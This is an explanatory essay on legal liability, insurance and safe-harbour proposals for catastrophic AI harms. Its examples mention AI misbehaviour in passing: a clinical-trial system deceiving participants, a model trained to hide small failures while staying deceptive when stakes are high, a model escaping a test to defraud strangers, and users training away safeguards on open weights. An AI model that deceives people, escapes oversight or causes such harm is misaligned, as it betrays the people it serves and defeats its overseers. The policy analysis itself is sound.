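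The last fraction adjusts for how closely the two risks move together. EP is the elasticity of the catastrophic risk with respect to the plaintiff's injury. It equals 1 if precautions that halve the chance of the injury also halve the chance of catastrophe, and 0.2 if they cut the chance of catastrophe by only 10 per cent. EA is the average elasticity for all the compensable harms. Suppose the clinical-trial system might deceive participants, with an elasticity of 1, or miscalculate their doses, with an elasticity of 0.2. If the expected compensable harm from each is the same, EA is 0.6. Of the $10 million in expected punitive damages, about $8.3 million would be for deception and $1.7 million for wrong doses, so the developer would gain much more by preventing deception.

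### What the Constitution allows

A $1 billion punitive award on a $10 million loss is 100 times the compensation, and Weil's clinical-trial award is 200 times. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court rejected punitive damages of 145 times the compensation and said that few awards above single-digit ratios would satisfy constitutional due process. If a court allowed only nine times the compensation, the developer would pay $90 million in punitive damages instead of $1 billion. Its expected punitive damages would be $900,000, or 9 per cent of the catastrophic risk.

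Weil replies that some precedents support high multiples. *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993) is probably the most useful to him. The Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on $19,000 of compensation, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more harm. But that harm would have fallen on the other party to the lawsuit. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court held that a jury can't use punitive damages to punish a company directly for harming people outside the case. Awarding a hundred trial participants $2 billion for a danger to the whole world would probably conflict with that rule, whatever the ratio of punitive damages to compensation.

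State law is another obstacle, because punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness. In the AXRP podcast episode *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil says he wants courts to drop that requirement but doesn't expect them to. State legislatures could drop it by statute, which Weil thinks might also ease the constitutional problem by giving companies fair notice of what they could owe. But notice alone wouldn't clearly allow a jury to punish a developer for risks to people outside the case.

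### Tiny probabilities and missing warnings

Even a court free to use the formula would need numbers that nobody has. If a jury put the chance of catastrophe at one in 100,000 instead of one in a million, the award would rise from $1 billion to $10 billion. Weil suggests that evaluators list the ways a model could cause a catastrophe and estimate, for each one, the chance that the model is capable of it and the chance that a capable model would do it. The total would be a lower bound because the list would be incomplete.

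Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, expects estimates to vary so much between cases that developers might find good lawyers a safer investment than safety research. Weil answers that juries can be inaccurate as long as they aren't biased, because developers respond to the average award they expect. This works only if developers can pay any award. Suppose the right award is $10 billion and juries are equally likely to choose $1 billion or $19 billion. A developer with $10 billion would pay $5.5 billion on average, because it would pay the low award in full but only $10 billion of the high one before going bankrupt.

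A jury will also have seen the system fail, but under Weil's rules the award has to reflect what a reasonable developer would have estimated when it trained or released the model. Experts can use the failure to help choose which dangers to examine, but they can't raise their estimates just because it happened.

A developer might also suppress the warning harms without reducing the catastrophic risk. For example, it could train a model never to deceive trial participants but leave it just as likely to deceive people when more is at stake. In a comment on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil accepts that this could happen and says this is why the formula should put heavy weight on the elasticity.

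The formula also raises the award as the warning harm becomes rarer. If the developer cuts the chance of the $10 million loss from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, and the risk of catastrophe stays the same, the punitive damages rise from $1 billion to $10 billion. The developer's expected punitive bill is still $10 million, so it saves only some compensation.

This protection fails once the award is more than the developer can pay. If the warning harm has a 0.01 per cent chance of happening, the formula sets the award at $100 billion. A developer with $10 billion would expect to pay only $1 million, so suppressing the warnings would save it $9 million. For that developer, the formula covers the whole risk only if the warning harm has at least a 0.1 per cent chance of happening. Weil acknowledges that his plan works badly if smaller failures are unlikely to come before catastrophic ones. Nobody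 knows how likely that is.

### Compulsory insurance

Compulsory insurance would make a developer pay before anything goes wrong. Under Weil's version, a regulator would estimate the worst harm a model could do, and the developer would need that much coverage to deploy the model.

In the earlier example, the developer with $500 million skipped $4 million of tests because they would have reduced its expected damages by only $3 million. If the law made it carry $1 billion of cover, the premium would be $10 million without the tests and $4 million with them, ignoring the insurer's costs and profit. The tests would save $6 million in premiums, so the developer would run them.

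Insurers can reward testing with lower premiums only if they know about it. They therefore have a reason to demand test results, inspect safeguards and refuse cover to developers that won't look for dangers. This could weaken developers' incentive to stay ignorant of risks, but what insurers learn would normally stay private. Critics of regulation by insurance also cite insurers that encouraged customers to comply superficially or hide information to avoid liability.

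Both sides of the debate over whether insurance would make AI safer can cite cyber insurance. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits insurers with helping to make multi-factor authentication standard (users must give a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone). Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) are more sceptical in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*. They say cyber insurers have struggled to price the risk of a particular company, and they expect the same problem with AI.

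Trout, who now works for an AI insurance start-up, partly concedes this in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*. He argues that insurers could still set premiums by the scale of a developer's operations. That would discourage developers from deploying models too quickly and widely, but it wouldn't reward one developer for being more careful than another of the same size.

Trout thinks that requiring many companies to carry about $100 million of insurance would achieve little if insurers could exclude catastrophes. The largest developers would use captives, which are insurance companies they own. He would instead require the few frontier developers to carry $2 billion or more of cover, for specified catastrophes only, and ban captives.

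Insurers might not sell that much. Trout estimates from conversations with them that they would charge 6 to 10 per cent of the limit for cover of up to a few hundred million dollars, or $18 million to $30 million for $300 million of cover. Typical cyber premiums are 0.05 to 0.5 per cent. He expects most insurers to refuse to provide more than about $500 million. He proposes that developers form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, under the threat that the government will otherwise force insurance companies to provide cover jointly. Members of a mutual would have a reason to check on each other, because they would all help pay for one member's disaster.

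In *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, Geistfeld objects that strict liability would make companies pay to insure injuries that victims' own policies, such as health insurance, already cover. This is a good argument against a broad insurance mandate for everyday accidents, but a weaker one against a narrow mandate for catastrophes that most policies exclude.

Insurance also depends on liability, as Weil and Arnold (2025) told the working group behind the California report. A company that nobody can sue has little reason to buy liability insurance, and its insurer has no claims to prevent. Even under strict liability, private insurance falls far short of covering the largest harms. Trout puts the limit on cover for one company at about $20 billion, and Weil has put it at about $10 billion. US agencies value a life at $10 million, so $10 billion would cover 1,000 deaths.

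### What nuclear power shows

The main precedent for insuring a possible catastrophe is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which governs liability for nuclear accidents in the United States. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes its three layers of coverage. Private insurers cover roughly the first $500 million, and the nuclear industry collectively covers about $13 billion more. The government is the third layer, but Congress has promised only to decide what to do if damages exceed the first two layers, not to pay in full.

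Nuclear insurers also help monitor plant safety. American Nuclear Insurers, which covers plants' liability to the public, employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and uses the results to set premiums. Another insurer, owned by the utilities, requires its members to join an industry safety body that runs its own inspections. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) describes a case in which a utility ignored warnings and the safety body took them to the utility's board and the federal regulator. The utility's chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs. An AI insurance mandate would need to produce this kind of disclosure.

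It's hard to say how much of the nuclear industry's safety record is due to insurance, because plants also face strict federal regulation and have inspectors on site. The upper layers of compensation are largely untested. Insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, far below the point at which other plants would have had to contribute.

Trout took his idea of capped strict liability from the Price-Anderson system for nuclear power. He suggests that raising the cap much above $200 billion wouldn't make developers more careful, because at that level they would already be taking the precautions available to them. Weil objects that any cap leaves the public to bear the worst risks. He thinks the Price-Anderson model makes sense for compensating victims but not for preventing AI catastrophes, because regulators know how to make a nuclear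 plant safe and nobody knows how to do that for arbitrarily capable AI. Weil's objection is strongest for Google and other companies with hundreds of billions of dollars in assets. A smaller developer would go bankrupt long before it reached Trout's cap, so the cap would hardly change its incentives.

The "shared residual liability" proposal described in Oxford Law Blogs (2025) resembles the second nuclear layer. If one developer couldn't pay its damages, its rivals would cover the rest, with riskier companies paying more. This would give developers a reason to care about each other's safety. But the proposal suggests estimating risk from figures such as computing power and AI revenue, so a company wouldn't pay less for taking better precautions.

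### The state as insurer of last resort

Trout makes the same criticism of the fees that nuclear operators paid for government indemnity, a promise to cover their liability. The government calculated each fee by multiplying the plant's maximum power by a fixed rate, so an operator couldn't lower its fee by running the plant more safely.

His alternative for AI is a compulsory government programme that would charge developers a risk-based fee before each large training run. For a one-in-a-million chance of a $10 trillion loss, the fee would be $10 million, the same as the developer's expected punitive damages under Weil's formula. But the developer would be certain to pay, and the government wouldn't have to wait for a warning harm or persuade a court to award 100 times the compensation.

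The government would still need the probability. Trout proposes regularly surveying experts, including the developers, and paying them with a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert gives an estimate, predicts what the others will say, and earns more if their own answer is more common than the group predicted. In theory, experts do best by answering honestly if they expect most of the others to do so. Developers would want to understate the risk, so Trout suggests ignoring a developer's answers when setting its own fee.

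The survey could bring out some of what developers know without revealing trade secrets, but it would produce only a probability, not the evidence behind it. Trout acknowledges that the method needs more testing. If the experts all underestimate a danger, even honest answers will give a fee that is too low.

*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) warns that state-backed compensation can leave the public with the losses while companies keep the profits. Trout argues that the public already carries this risk, since no government can credibly promise to withhold help after a disaster, and that charging for the coverage in advance is better than providing it free. He would spend the fees on safety research and other public programmes. For human extinction, the fee would really be a tax on risk, because the government couldn't pay any claims either.

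### What insurers cover now

Few ordinary business insurance policies mention AI, but courts tend to read ambiguous policies in the customer's favour. When Trout wrote in December 2025, brokers generally expected existing policies to cover most of the AI losses seen by then, such as those from false answers and copyright claims. These policies were less likely to cover catastrophes, because they almost always excluded warlike acts, nuclear harm and the failure of critical infrastructure.

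Insurers have since been adding exclusions for AI itself. According to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, The Information reported in April 2026 that state regulators had approved more than 80 per cent of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. That figure is a share of requests, so it doesn't show how many companies have lost cover, but it suggests that regulators are doing little to stop these exclusions.

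The retreat is understandable, because AI can fail two traditional tests of whether a risk is insurable. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) lists such tests, which include whether losses occur at random and whether the largest possible loss has a limit. AI can fail both because one flaw in a popular model could injure the clients of thousands of customers in the same week.

Some start-ups, however, are competing to price AI risk or offer dedicated cover. A post from the Institute for Law & AI names Armilla AI, Testudo, Vouch and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company among them. They may teach insurers a good deal about everyday failures, which produce claims to learn from, but few insurers have any reason to study a catastrophe that has never happened, and so has produced no claims, without an insurance mandate.

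## What wider liability could cost: innovation, small firms and open models

The direct costs of liability are damages and insurance premiums. Developers, investors and trade groups argue that wider liability would also keep useful products off the market, shut out small companies and push research abroad. They made most of these arguments in 2024, when California came close to enacting a law on frontier models.

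### The fight over SB 1047

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and over $100 million to train. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to stop these models from causing or "materially enabling" a critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They would also have needed a written safety protocol, the ability to shut their models down and, from 2026, a yearly outside audit.

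Only the attorney general could seek damages under the bill, including punitive damages, while injured people would have relied on ordinary tort law. If a violation caused injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the state could also claim a penalty of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, rising to 30 per cent for later violations. For a model trained with $200 million of computing power, the maximum penalty would have been $20 million for a first violation and $60 million for a later one.

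Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio also backed it. Supporters' main argument was that the industry's voluntary safety commitments are unenforceable (Michigan Public, 2024).

Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He said it could give the public a "false sense of security" because it covered only the largest models, and smaller ones might be just as dangerous (Los Angeles Times, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, 2024). He agreed that the state shouldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting. He therefore did not reject liability itself, although its opponents had worked hard for the veto.

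### A standard that nobody can define in advance

In a letter requesting the veto, the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked whether releasing a model could ever be reasonable if the developer can't completely rule out that someone will use it to cause a critical harm. SIIA and CTA (2024), two technology trade associations, argued that the bill relied on standards for measuring the risk of misuse, and that no such standards exist. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) argued that courts might eventually clarify a vague law, but that the uncertainty would deter developers in the meantime.

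The Chamber's question is fairly easy to answer, because reasonable care has never meant eliminating all risk. Surgeons work under the same standard. The bill also listed factors for a court to weigh, such as how a developer's safety protocol compared with those of its rivals. The trade associations' point about measurement is harder to dismiss, since a court can't easily judge a developer's tests if experts disagree about what the tests show.

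Anthropic (2024) ran into this problem when it first applied its safety policy to a product launch. Its leaders had spent months writing the policy, but they still found many ambiguities. Anthropic nevertheless concluded that the state should rely more on liability. In a July letter, it proposed that developers write their own protocols, and that a developer share liability for a catastrophe if shortcomings in its protocol materially contributed. This is close to Weil's view that developers should work out for themselves how to prevent harm.

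This disagreement is partly about facts. If evaluations become better at predicting harm, reasonable care will be easier to define. Strict liability would remove the need to define it, but the trade groups would object to that even more.

### Paying for other people's crimes

The Chamber compared SB 1047 to making an engine designer guarantee that nobody would ever build a dangerous car with the engine. It also gave a more realistic example, in which a stranger fine-tunes a model on chemical or nuclear weapons data that the developer had left out. The Chamber would hold the stranger responsible, as existing law does.

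The comparison overstates what the bill required, which was reasonable care, not a guarantee. The bill also excluded harms that the developer's work didn't cause or materially enable. But the Chamber has a point about fairness, because even a careful developer could face an expensive lawsuit over a crime it did nothing to encourage.

Anthropic answered that AI differs from other tools criminals use. A laptop maker can't realistically stop a terrorist from using its laptop to plan an attack, but a developer can in principle train a model to refuse to help. Anthropic concluded that developers have a duty to investigate catastrophic misuse and take reasonable measures against it. How well such training works is a factual question, and the answer differs for models that others can retrain.

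Even perfect information wouldn't settle who should pay when the developer was careful and the criminal has no money. Punishing a terrorist doesn't compensate thousands of victims. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) argues that the developer should pay even when it was careful, as companies that use explosives do. It adds that victims can't be expected to prove carelessness when the developer holds the evidence. Opponents think it's unfair to make a company pay if it did nothing wrong.

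### Costs that only large companies can bear

Andreessen Horowitz argued that large companies have "armies of lawyers" while start-ups spend most of their money on computing power. It said the bill's $100 million threshold gave start-ups little protection, because several it had funded had raised more than that. But the threshold applied to the amount spent on computing power to train one model, not the amount a company had raised.

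The firm also expected the threshold to go out of date, like 1990s export controls on "supercomputers" that would now apply to phones. This is a good criticism of a threshold based only on computing operations, but SB 1047 also required a model to cost more than $100 million to train, adjusted for inflation, so cheaper computing alone wouldn't have brought small companies under the law.

The indirect effects are more worrying. Most AI start-ups build on another company's model, and they could lose access if the developer decided their line of business was too risky. The ARCH Act would exempt start-ups and other deployers from its strict liability, but it couldn't make a developer keep selling to them.

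### Useful products that never appear

The trade groups SIIA and CTA warned that SB 1047 would effectively prohibit the release of models that people can adapt to almost any use, because nobody can anticipate every misuse. Supporters can reply that holding back dangerous models is one of the purposes of liability. But a developer that pays for the harm and receives only part of the benefit may also hold back models that would do more good than harm.

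In the earlier example, a model still has $4 million of expected harm after $4 million of tests. If releasing it would earn the developer $6 million and give users another $10 million of benefits they don't pay for, society would gain $8 million. But under strict liability the developer would lose $2 million, so it wouldn't release the model. Under negligence it would pay only for the tests, so it would release the model. This is probably the best economic argument against strict liability for AI, though its strength depends on how large the unpaid benefits and uncompensated harms are.

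Studies of other industries don't support the claim that liability generally reduces innovation. *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (Viscusi and Moore, 1993) found that low to moderate liability costs increased manufacturers' product innovation, while very high costs reduced it. At the average level of liability in the sample, liability raised research spending relative to company size by 15 per cent, for example from 2 per cent of sales to 2.3 per cent. One explanation for the increase is that companies look for safer designs to avoid paying damages.

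Viscusi and Moore compared large US companies in the 1980s, measuring liability by what they paid for liability insurance. Companies that do more research may also sell newer, riskier products and pay higher premiums for that reason, so the comparison can't fully establish that liability led companies to do more research.

The industry's most useful evidence comes from medical implants. In 1990 a maker of jaw implants called Vitek went bankrupt, and many of its patients sued DuPont, which had supplied a polymer for the implants and could afford to pay. Makers of silicone breast implants ran into similar trouble. Large chemical companies concluded that implants weren't worth the legal risk, and many stopped supplying materials for them.

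Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation*, compared US patents for implants with patents for other medical devices between 1985 and 1995. They excluded jaw and breast implants, whose failures could have distorted the result. After 1990, implant patenting fell by 36 per cent relative to other devices. Patenting by US companies also fell relative to patenting by foreign companies, which could more easily buy polymers elsewhere. This suggests the loss of suppliers was an important cause.

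The decline affected companies of all sizes, though the six largest suffered less. It included the most frequently cited patents. DuPont's own polymer research didn't slow down, because implants were a tiny part of its business. DuPont could drop implant makers without losing much business, but they had few alternatives.

A frontier developer that sells one general-purpose product to hospitals, banks and game studios could be in DuPont's position. If hospitals account for little of its revenue but most of the lawsuits against it, it may stop serving them. Galasso and Luo name AI as a field where this could happen, particularly if the companies building on the technology are small and likely to go bankrupt when sued.

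But DuPont knew little about implants and left safety testing to the companies that made them, whereas a frontier developer trains its model's behaviour and is often the only company able to correct it. In 1998 Congress protected suppliers of implant materials from liability, but only if the materials weren't defective and the supplier took no part in designing or making the implant. Implant patenting recovered over the next four or five years, possibly because of the law. A similar rule for AI might protect a developer when a hospital's badly designed app causes harm, but not when the model itself produces false drug doses.

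Galasso and Luo put the cost of the missing implants at $4.1 billion a year or more. They call the figure illustrative. It doesn't fully account for injuries that patients avoided because fewer risky devices reached the market, so it can't show whether society was worse off overall.

Galasso and Luo's later work on lawsuits against manufacturers themselves is less alarming. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (2024) followed 45 leading medical device companies from 1995 to 2020. While major litigation was under way, defendants were about 40 per cent less likely to apply for approval of a new device in the same category. Applications recovered after the litigation ended, those in other categories were unaffected, and the companies' patenting didn't slow. Devices introduced during and after the lawsuits were also safer.

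The litigation lasted about seven years on average, which would be a very long delay in AI. Companies may wait to redesign their products partly because plaintiffs can sometimes use a redesign as evidence, though OpenAI and Character.AI changed their chatbots while families were suing them.

None of this research measures liability's effect on frontier developers. Patents are a poor measure of progress in AI, and the companies in these studies weren't facing claims for a trillion-dollar catastrophe. The dispute over innovation is mostly factual, and the available evidence suggests that moderate liability is unlikely to stop AI research. Nobody knows how much liability would be too much, and developers have an incentive to give a low estimate.

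### Research moving elsewhere

In its letter opposing SB 1047, OpenAI (2024) predicted that engineers and entrepreneurs would leave California. Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, replied that it would apply to companies doing business in the state wherever they had their headquarters. If he was right, a developer that moved to Texas would still have been covered unless it also gave up its Californian customers.

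Andreessen Horowitz offered evidence that companies might relocate to avoid liability, pointing out that Apple and Meta had withheld some AI products from the European Union because of its regulations. But withholding products is different from moving laboratories. A country with weaker laws could still attract research if its companies served only domestic customers.

OpenAI said little about liability in its letter. Its main demand was for federal rules instead of "a patchwork of state laws", and it has since become more flexible about that. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) reports that OpenAI told Illinois senators in April 2026 that it was open to a coordinated, state-led approach. Both OpenAI and Anthropic supported the resulting law, which requires yearly independent audits. TechNet, a trade group that had signed the Chamber's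 letter in 2024, objected that auditors would have no established standards to apply.

This doesn't mean that OpenAI now accepts broad liability. The Illinois law caps penalties at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Under SB 1047, the maximum penalty for a first violation would have been more than $10 million for any newly trained model large enough to be covered, and the developer could also have owed damages.

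Anthropic's position changed as the California bill did. In July 2024 it refused to support the bill as it then stood, and Fortune (2024) describes the company as heavily involved in the amendments that followed. In August Anthropic (2024) wrote that considering safety protocols when assessing liability would create "real incentives" to take foreseeable risks seriously. It still objected to some of the enforcement allowed before any harm had occurred, and it did not explicitly endorse the bill.

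Other companies are trying to shape the new rules. *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (McQue, 2026) reports that technology companies want state chatbot laws to exempt some of their key products. Meta and Andreessen Horowitz have both funded political groups that campaign against strict state AI regulation.

### Open-weight models

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse, correct a flaw and cut off a dangerous user. Once it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, it can't do any of this for the copies people download. Users can train away the safeguards and share the altered model, and the developer may never learn who has it.

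The California Chamber of Commerce argued that liability would end the open release of large models, because developers would have to answer for what strangers did with them "years, if not decades" later. Open-weight developers also have trouble passing on the cost of liability. A company that charges for each use of its model can raise its price to cover expected damages, but a developer can't do this if it gives the weights away.

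Liability could put the benefits of open release at risk. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce says open release lets people find and patch flaws quickly, and the AI Alliance, which promotes open AI development, warns that start-ups would otherwise depend more on proprietary systems. The argument about patches is only partly right, because publishing a corrected model doesn't remove the flawed copies. But outsiders can study open weights without the developer's permission, so liability that discouraged open release could reduce what the public knows about how these models work.

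The argument for holding open-weight developers responsible starts from the same loss of control. Their last chance to prevent harm is before release, so they should be especially careful then. For example, they could retrain a model to remove its safeguards and see what it will do. SB 1047 would have required a developer's protocol to explain how its tests addressed later modifications.

Some objections to the bill's treatment of open models were out of date by the time it passed. Andreessen Horowitz complained in early August that developers would need to be able to shut down models they no longer controlled. The final text required this only for models the developer controlled. It also treated anyone who spent more than $10 million on sufficiently extensive fine-tuning as the developer of a new model.

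The bill was less clear about cheaper changes. Its definition of a fine-tuned "derivative" mentioned only fine-tuning that cost more than $10 million, although removing a model's safeguards usually costs far less. The omission was probably a drafting mistake, and courts might have had to decide whether the original developer was responsible for models modified for less.

Some approaches fall between full liability and a complete exemption. The ARCH Act would make open-weight developers strictly liable only for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes, and only for five years after release. The EU's revised directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, but a company that builds the software into a commercial product can be liable for it. The EU approach works well when a company uses a volunteer's code in its app, but it does little for the victims of a criminal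 who downloads a model and uses it directly, because no company has built the model into a product.

SIIA and CTA also warned that American liability would send users to less safe foreign models. This argument is stronger now that the best open-weight models are Chinese. A US court may struggle to collect damages from a Chinese developer, so liability could discourage American releases while leaving criminals with plenty of alternatives. Victims could still sue an American company that deploys a Chinese model, but they would have no deployer to sue if a criminal ran the model at home.

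The danger that one more open model adds depends on what people can already download. SB 1047 accounted for this only in part. It excluded harms from information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere, unless the only other sources were other large AI models. A developer therefore couldn't have used the exclusion by showing that a rival's model would have given a criminal the same instructions.

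Better evidence about the danger of open models wouldn't settle who should pay if a careful developer releases one and a stranger alters it and causes a disaster. If the law exempts the developer and the stranger has no money, the victims bear the loss unless the government compensates them. Under strict liability, the developer pays as much as it can, even though it may have earned nothing from the release and many others have benefited from the free model.

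## Immunity in exchange for disclosure, and federal pre-emption of state law

Some critics of liability would shield only developers that publish specified information or pass an outside certification, and only from some lawsuits. Lawyers call this conditional shield a safe harbour. Its main attraction is that the information comes out before an accident, whereas discovery may produce it years afterwards, or never if the parties settle.

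### The RISE Act

In June 2025, Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the RISE Act (U.S. Senate, *S. 2081*, 2025). It would protect a developer when its product makes an error while a "learned professional", such as a doctor or lawyer, is using it to serve a client. For example, it could protect the developer of a hospital's AI product that recommends ten times the safe dose of a drug for a small child, if a doctor then prescribes that dose.

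To claim immunity, the developer must have published a model card and a model specification before deploying the product, and kept both up to date. The model card describes the training data, the tests and their results, the product's limitations and the safeguards against errors. The model specification sets out the instructions that shape the product's default behaviour. The developer must also tell professionals clearly how the product fails and what it is suitable for. It can redact parts of the specification only to protect trade secrets unrelated to safety, and must justify each redaction in writing.

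No official would check any of this in advance. A judge would probably be the first to look closely, after someone had been hurt and the developer had claimed immunity. The judge would compare the model card with industry standards and with what rivals publish, so a card with little detail would be enough if every developer published one like it. This is a weaker test than the one in the tugboat case, where the court could find a whole industry careless.

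If the documents passed, the child's parents couldn't sue the developer for ordinary negligence or a defective product in any state. They could still sue over recklessness, wilful misconduct, fraud or knowing misrepresentation. They could also sue the doctor, but a doctor with good reason to trust the product might not have been negligent, in which case nobody would pay. The Act wouldn't affect the families suing over chatbots and suicide, because no professional was using ChatGPT to serve a client in those cases.

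A developer that discovers a serious new kind of failure has 30 days to update its documents. If it misses the deadline, it loses immunity only for later harm that the missing update caused. If the developer learns of the dosing error on 1 March and the child is poisoned on 20 March, the developer is probably immune, even though it knew about the error and the hospital didn't. If the child is poisoned on 10 April instead, the parents can sue, as long as a proper warning would have stopped the doctor. Because the 30 days start when the developer discovers the failure, a developer can avoid the deadline by not looking for new failures.

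The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee. Its planned starting date, 1 December 2025, passed without Congress enacting it.

### Dean Ball's private certifiers

Ball (2025) proposes in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that private certifiers check developers before harm occurs. A government commission would license several certifiers with technical expertise and no ties to the AI industry. Each would publish its own standards for safety and security. A developer could choose a certifier, which would audit it once a year, or stay outside the scheme and remain exposed to lawsuits.

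Ball suggests that good governance might include telling the public about evaluations and risks, and giving the government early access to models, but he would let each certifier set its own disclosure requirements. Much of what a developer revealed might therefore reach only its auditor.

In return, a certified developer would be immune from tort claims over other people's misuse of its models, unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. If a fraudster used a certified model to empty bank accounts, the victims couldn't sue the developer for ordinary carelessness. Ball would also keep liability for accidents that don't involve misuse. His example is an OpenAI model that escapes from a test and starts defrauding strangers, which is close to what OpenAI's models did to Hugging Face the following year.

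A developer would lose its protection if its certifier found that it wasn't following the standards. If the commission revoked a certifier's licence, all of that certifier's clients would lose their protection at once.

Ball thinks tort law works reasonably well for most harm from AI, but not for misuse of a "platform" technology that everything else depends on. Victims of telephone fraud can't sue the phone company, and nobody sues a power company because a criminal used electricity. He imagines a spring whose water gives apes human intelligence, and asks whether the person selling the water should be liable for everything anyone does with it. He also expects plaintiffs to sue whoever has the most money. For example, the Chinese start-up Monica sold an AI agent, Manus, that ran partly on Anthropic's model. If a company had caused harm with Manus, Anthropic would have been the easiest target,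 however little it had contributed.

The comparison with phones and electricity has two weaknesses. First, as Anthropic has argued, a developer can train its model to refuse requests. Second, as Ball acknowledges, many platform industries are among the most heavily regulated in America. Their immunity came with duties that frontier developers mostly don't have, although certification would impose some.

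### California's SB 813

State senator Jerry McNerney put a similar idea into a California bill, SB 813. The March 2025 version offered civil immunity for harm from any certified model or application, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). The attorney general would choose the certifiers. They would have to be financially independent and serve three-year terms, according to Reason Foundation's *California's Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety*.

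By May the immunity had shrunk to a rebuttable presumption that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, as described in the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). A court would assume reasonable care until the victim proved otherwise. According to Plural Policy's digest of the bill, the presumption applies only to claims for personal injury and property damage.

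The presumption would have had a limited effect on negligence suits, because the plaintiff already has to prove carelessness. Certification would mainly have given the developer persuasive evidence to show a jury. It probably wouldn't have affected strict liability claims.

The Legislature passed SB 813 in 2026. MLex carried McNerney's statement that California was acting because Washington was "unable or unwilling to do so."

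### A shield for catastrophes in Illinois

In February 2026 Bill Cunningham, a Democratic state senator, introduced SB 3444, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026). It covered disasters that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or caused at least $1 billion of property damage. It applied only if an AI model had enabled a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or had acted on its own in a way that would be a crime if a human did it.

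A developer wouldn't be liable for such a disaster unless it had caused it intentionally or recklessly. To qualify for this protection, it had to publish a safety protocol, follow it until the model's release, and then publish a summary of its test results. It could redact trade secrets and other "proprietary information" without explaining why. It could skip both documents if it didn't reasonably foresee that the new model would differ materially from one it had already evaluated. The bill didn't assign anyone to check whether developers met these conditions.

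Because of the threshold, a careless developer whose model caused $900 million of damage in a cyberattack could have owed the full amount, while one whose model caused $1.1 billion would have owed nothing. The ARCH Act instead uses similar thresholds to make developers strictly liable.

OpenAI supported the bill. A spokesperson said the bill's approach reduced the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*). Anthropic opposed the bill as a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability." Weil told Munis that the approach was "pretty indefensible" because developers would get almost complete protection from these claims in return for very little.

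In May OpenAI told the Illinois Senate that it did not support the safe harbour and had backed the bill for its contribution to a coordinated approach to safety (testimony reproduced in Miller, *It's just a bill*, 2026). That explanation is hard to reconcile with the bill's text. Developers had to publish the documents only if they wanted the safe harbour, so without it the bill would have done almost nothing. On 22 May the Senate sent the bill back to the Assignments committee (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026).

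### Is the disclosure worth the deterrence?

In the earlier example, $4 million of tests cut a model's expected harm from $10 million to $4 million. A developer with immunity pays no damages either way, so it may skip the tests. If it does, the total cost to society, counting both testing and expected harm, rises from $8 million to $10 million. To offset that increase, disclosure would have to prevent at least $2 million, or a fifth, of the expected harm.

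The RISE Act might achieve this for some products. A hospital that learns a model is unreliable on children's doses can stop using it for children or buy a different one. Developers would then have a commercial reason to test and improve their products, even with immunity. SB 3444 offered much less, because people living near the target of a chemical attack can do nothing with a developer's safety report. Officials and journalists might use the report to pressure the developer, but the developer could redact much of it.

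Both bills would keep some deterrence through their exceptions for recklessness. A developer that skipped a test every rival ran, after its own staff had warned of the danger, could still lose in court. But the victim would need to know about the warning, and immunity could end the case before discovery produced the documents that showed it. The public might therefore lose access to developers' internal documents, even as it gained the ones they write for publication.

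Certification could do better than publication alone, because a certifier can require the $4 million of tests. Developers would accept that if immunity was worth more to them than the tests cost. In theory, a careful developer gains little from immunity, because it isn't liable under negligence law anyway. Ball responds that developers can't know what a jury will consider careful, and that certification would let them know in advance. That certainty is a real benefit, but immunity would be worth even more to a developer that expected a jury to find it careless.

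Ball would let developers choose between certification and ordinary tort law, and calls this a kind of market test. Their choices would show which system developers prefer, but not which prevents more harm, because the victims don't get to choose.

### Would certifiers compete on leniency?

Because developers can leave a certifier, it has a reason to go easy on them. Ball's main safeguard is that all of a certifier's clients lose protection if it loses its licence. A careful developer would therefore avoid a lax certifier, in case another client caused a disaster. He also suggests requiring certifiers' staff to sell their shares in AI companies, and barring people who recently worked in the industry from certifiers' boards.

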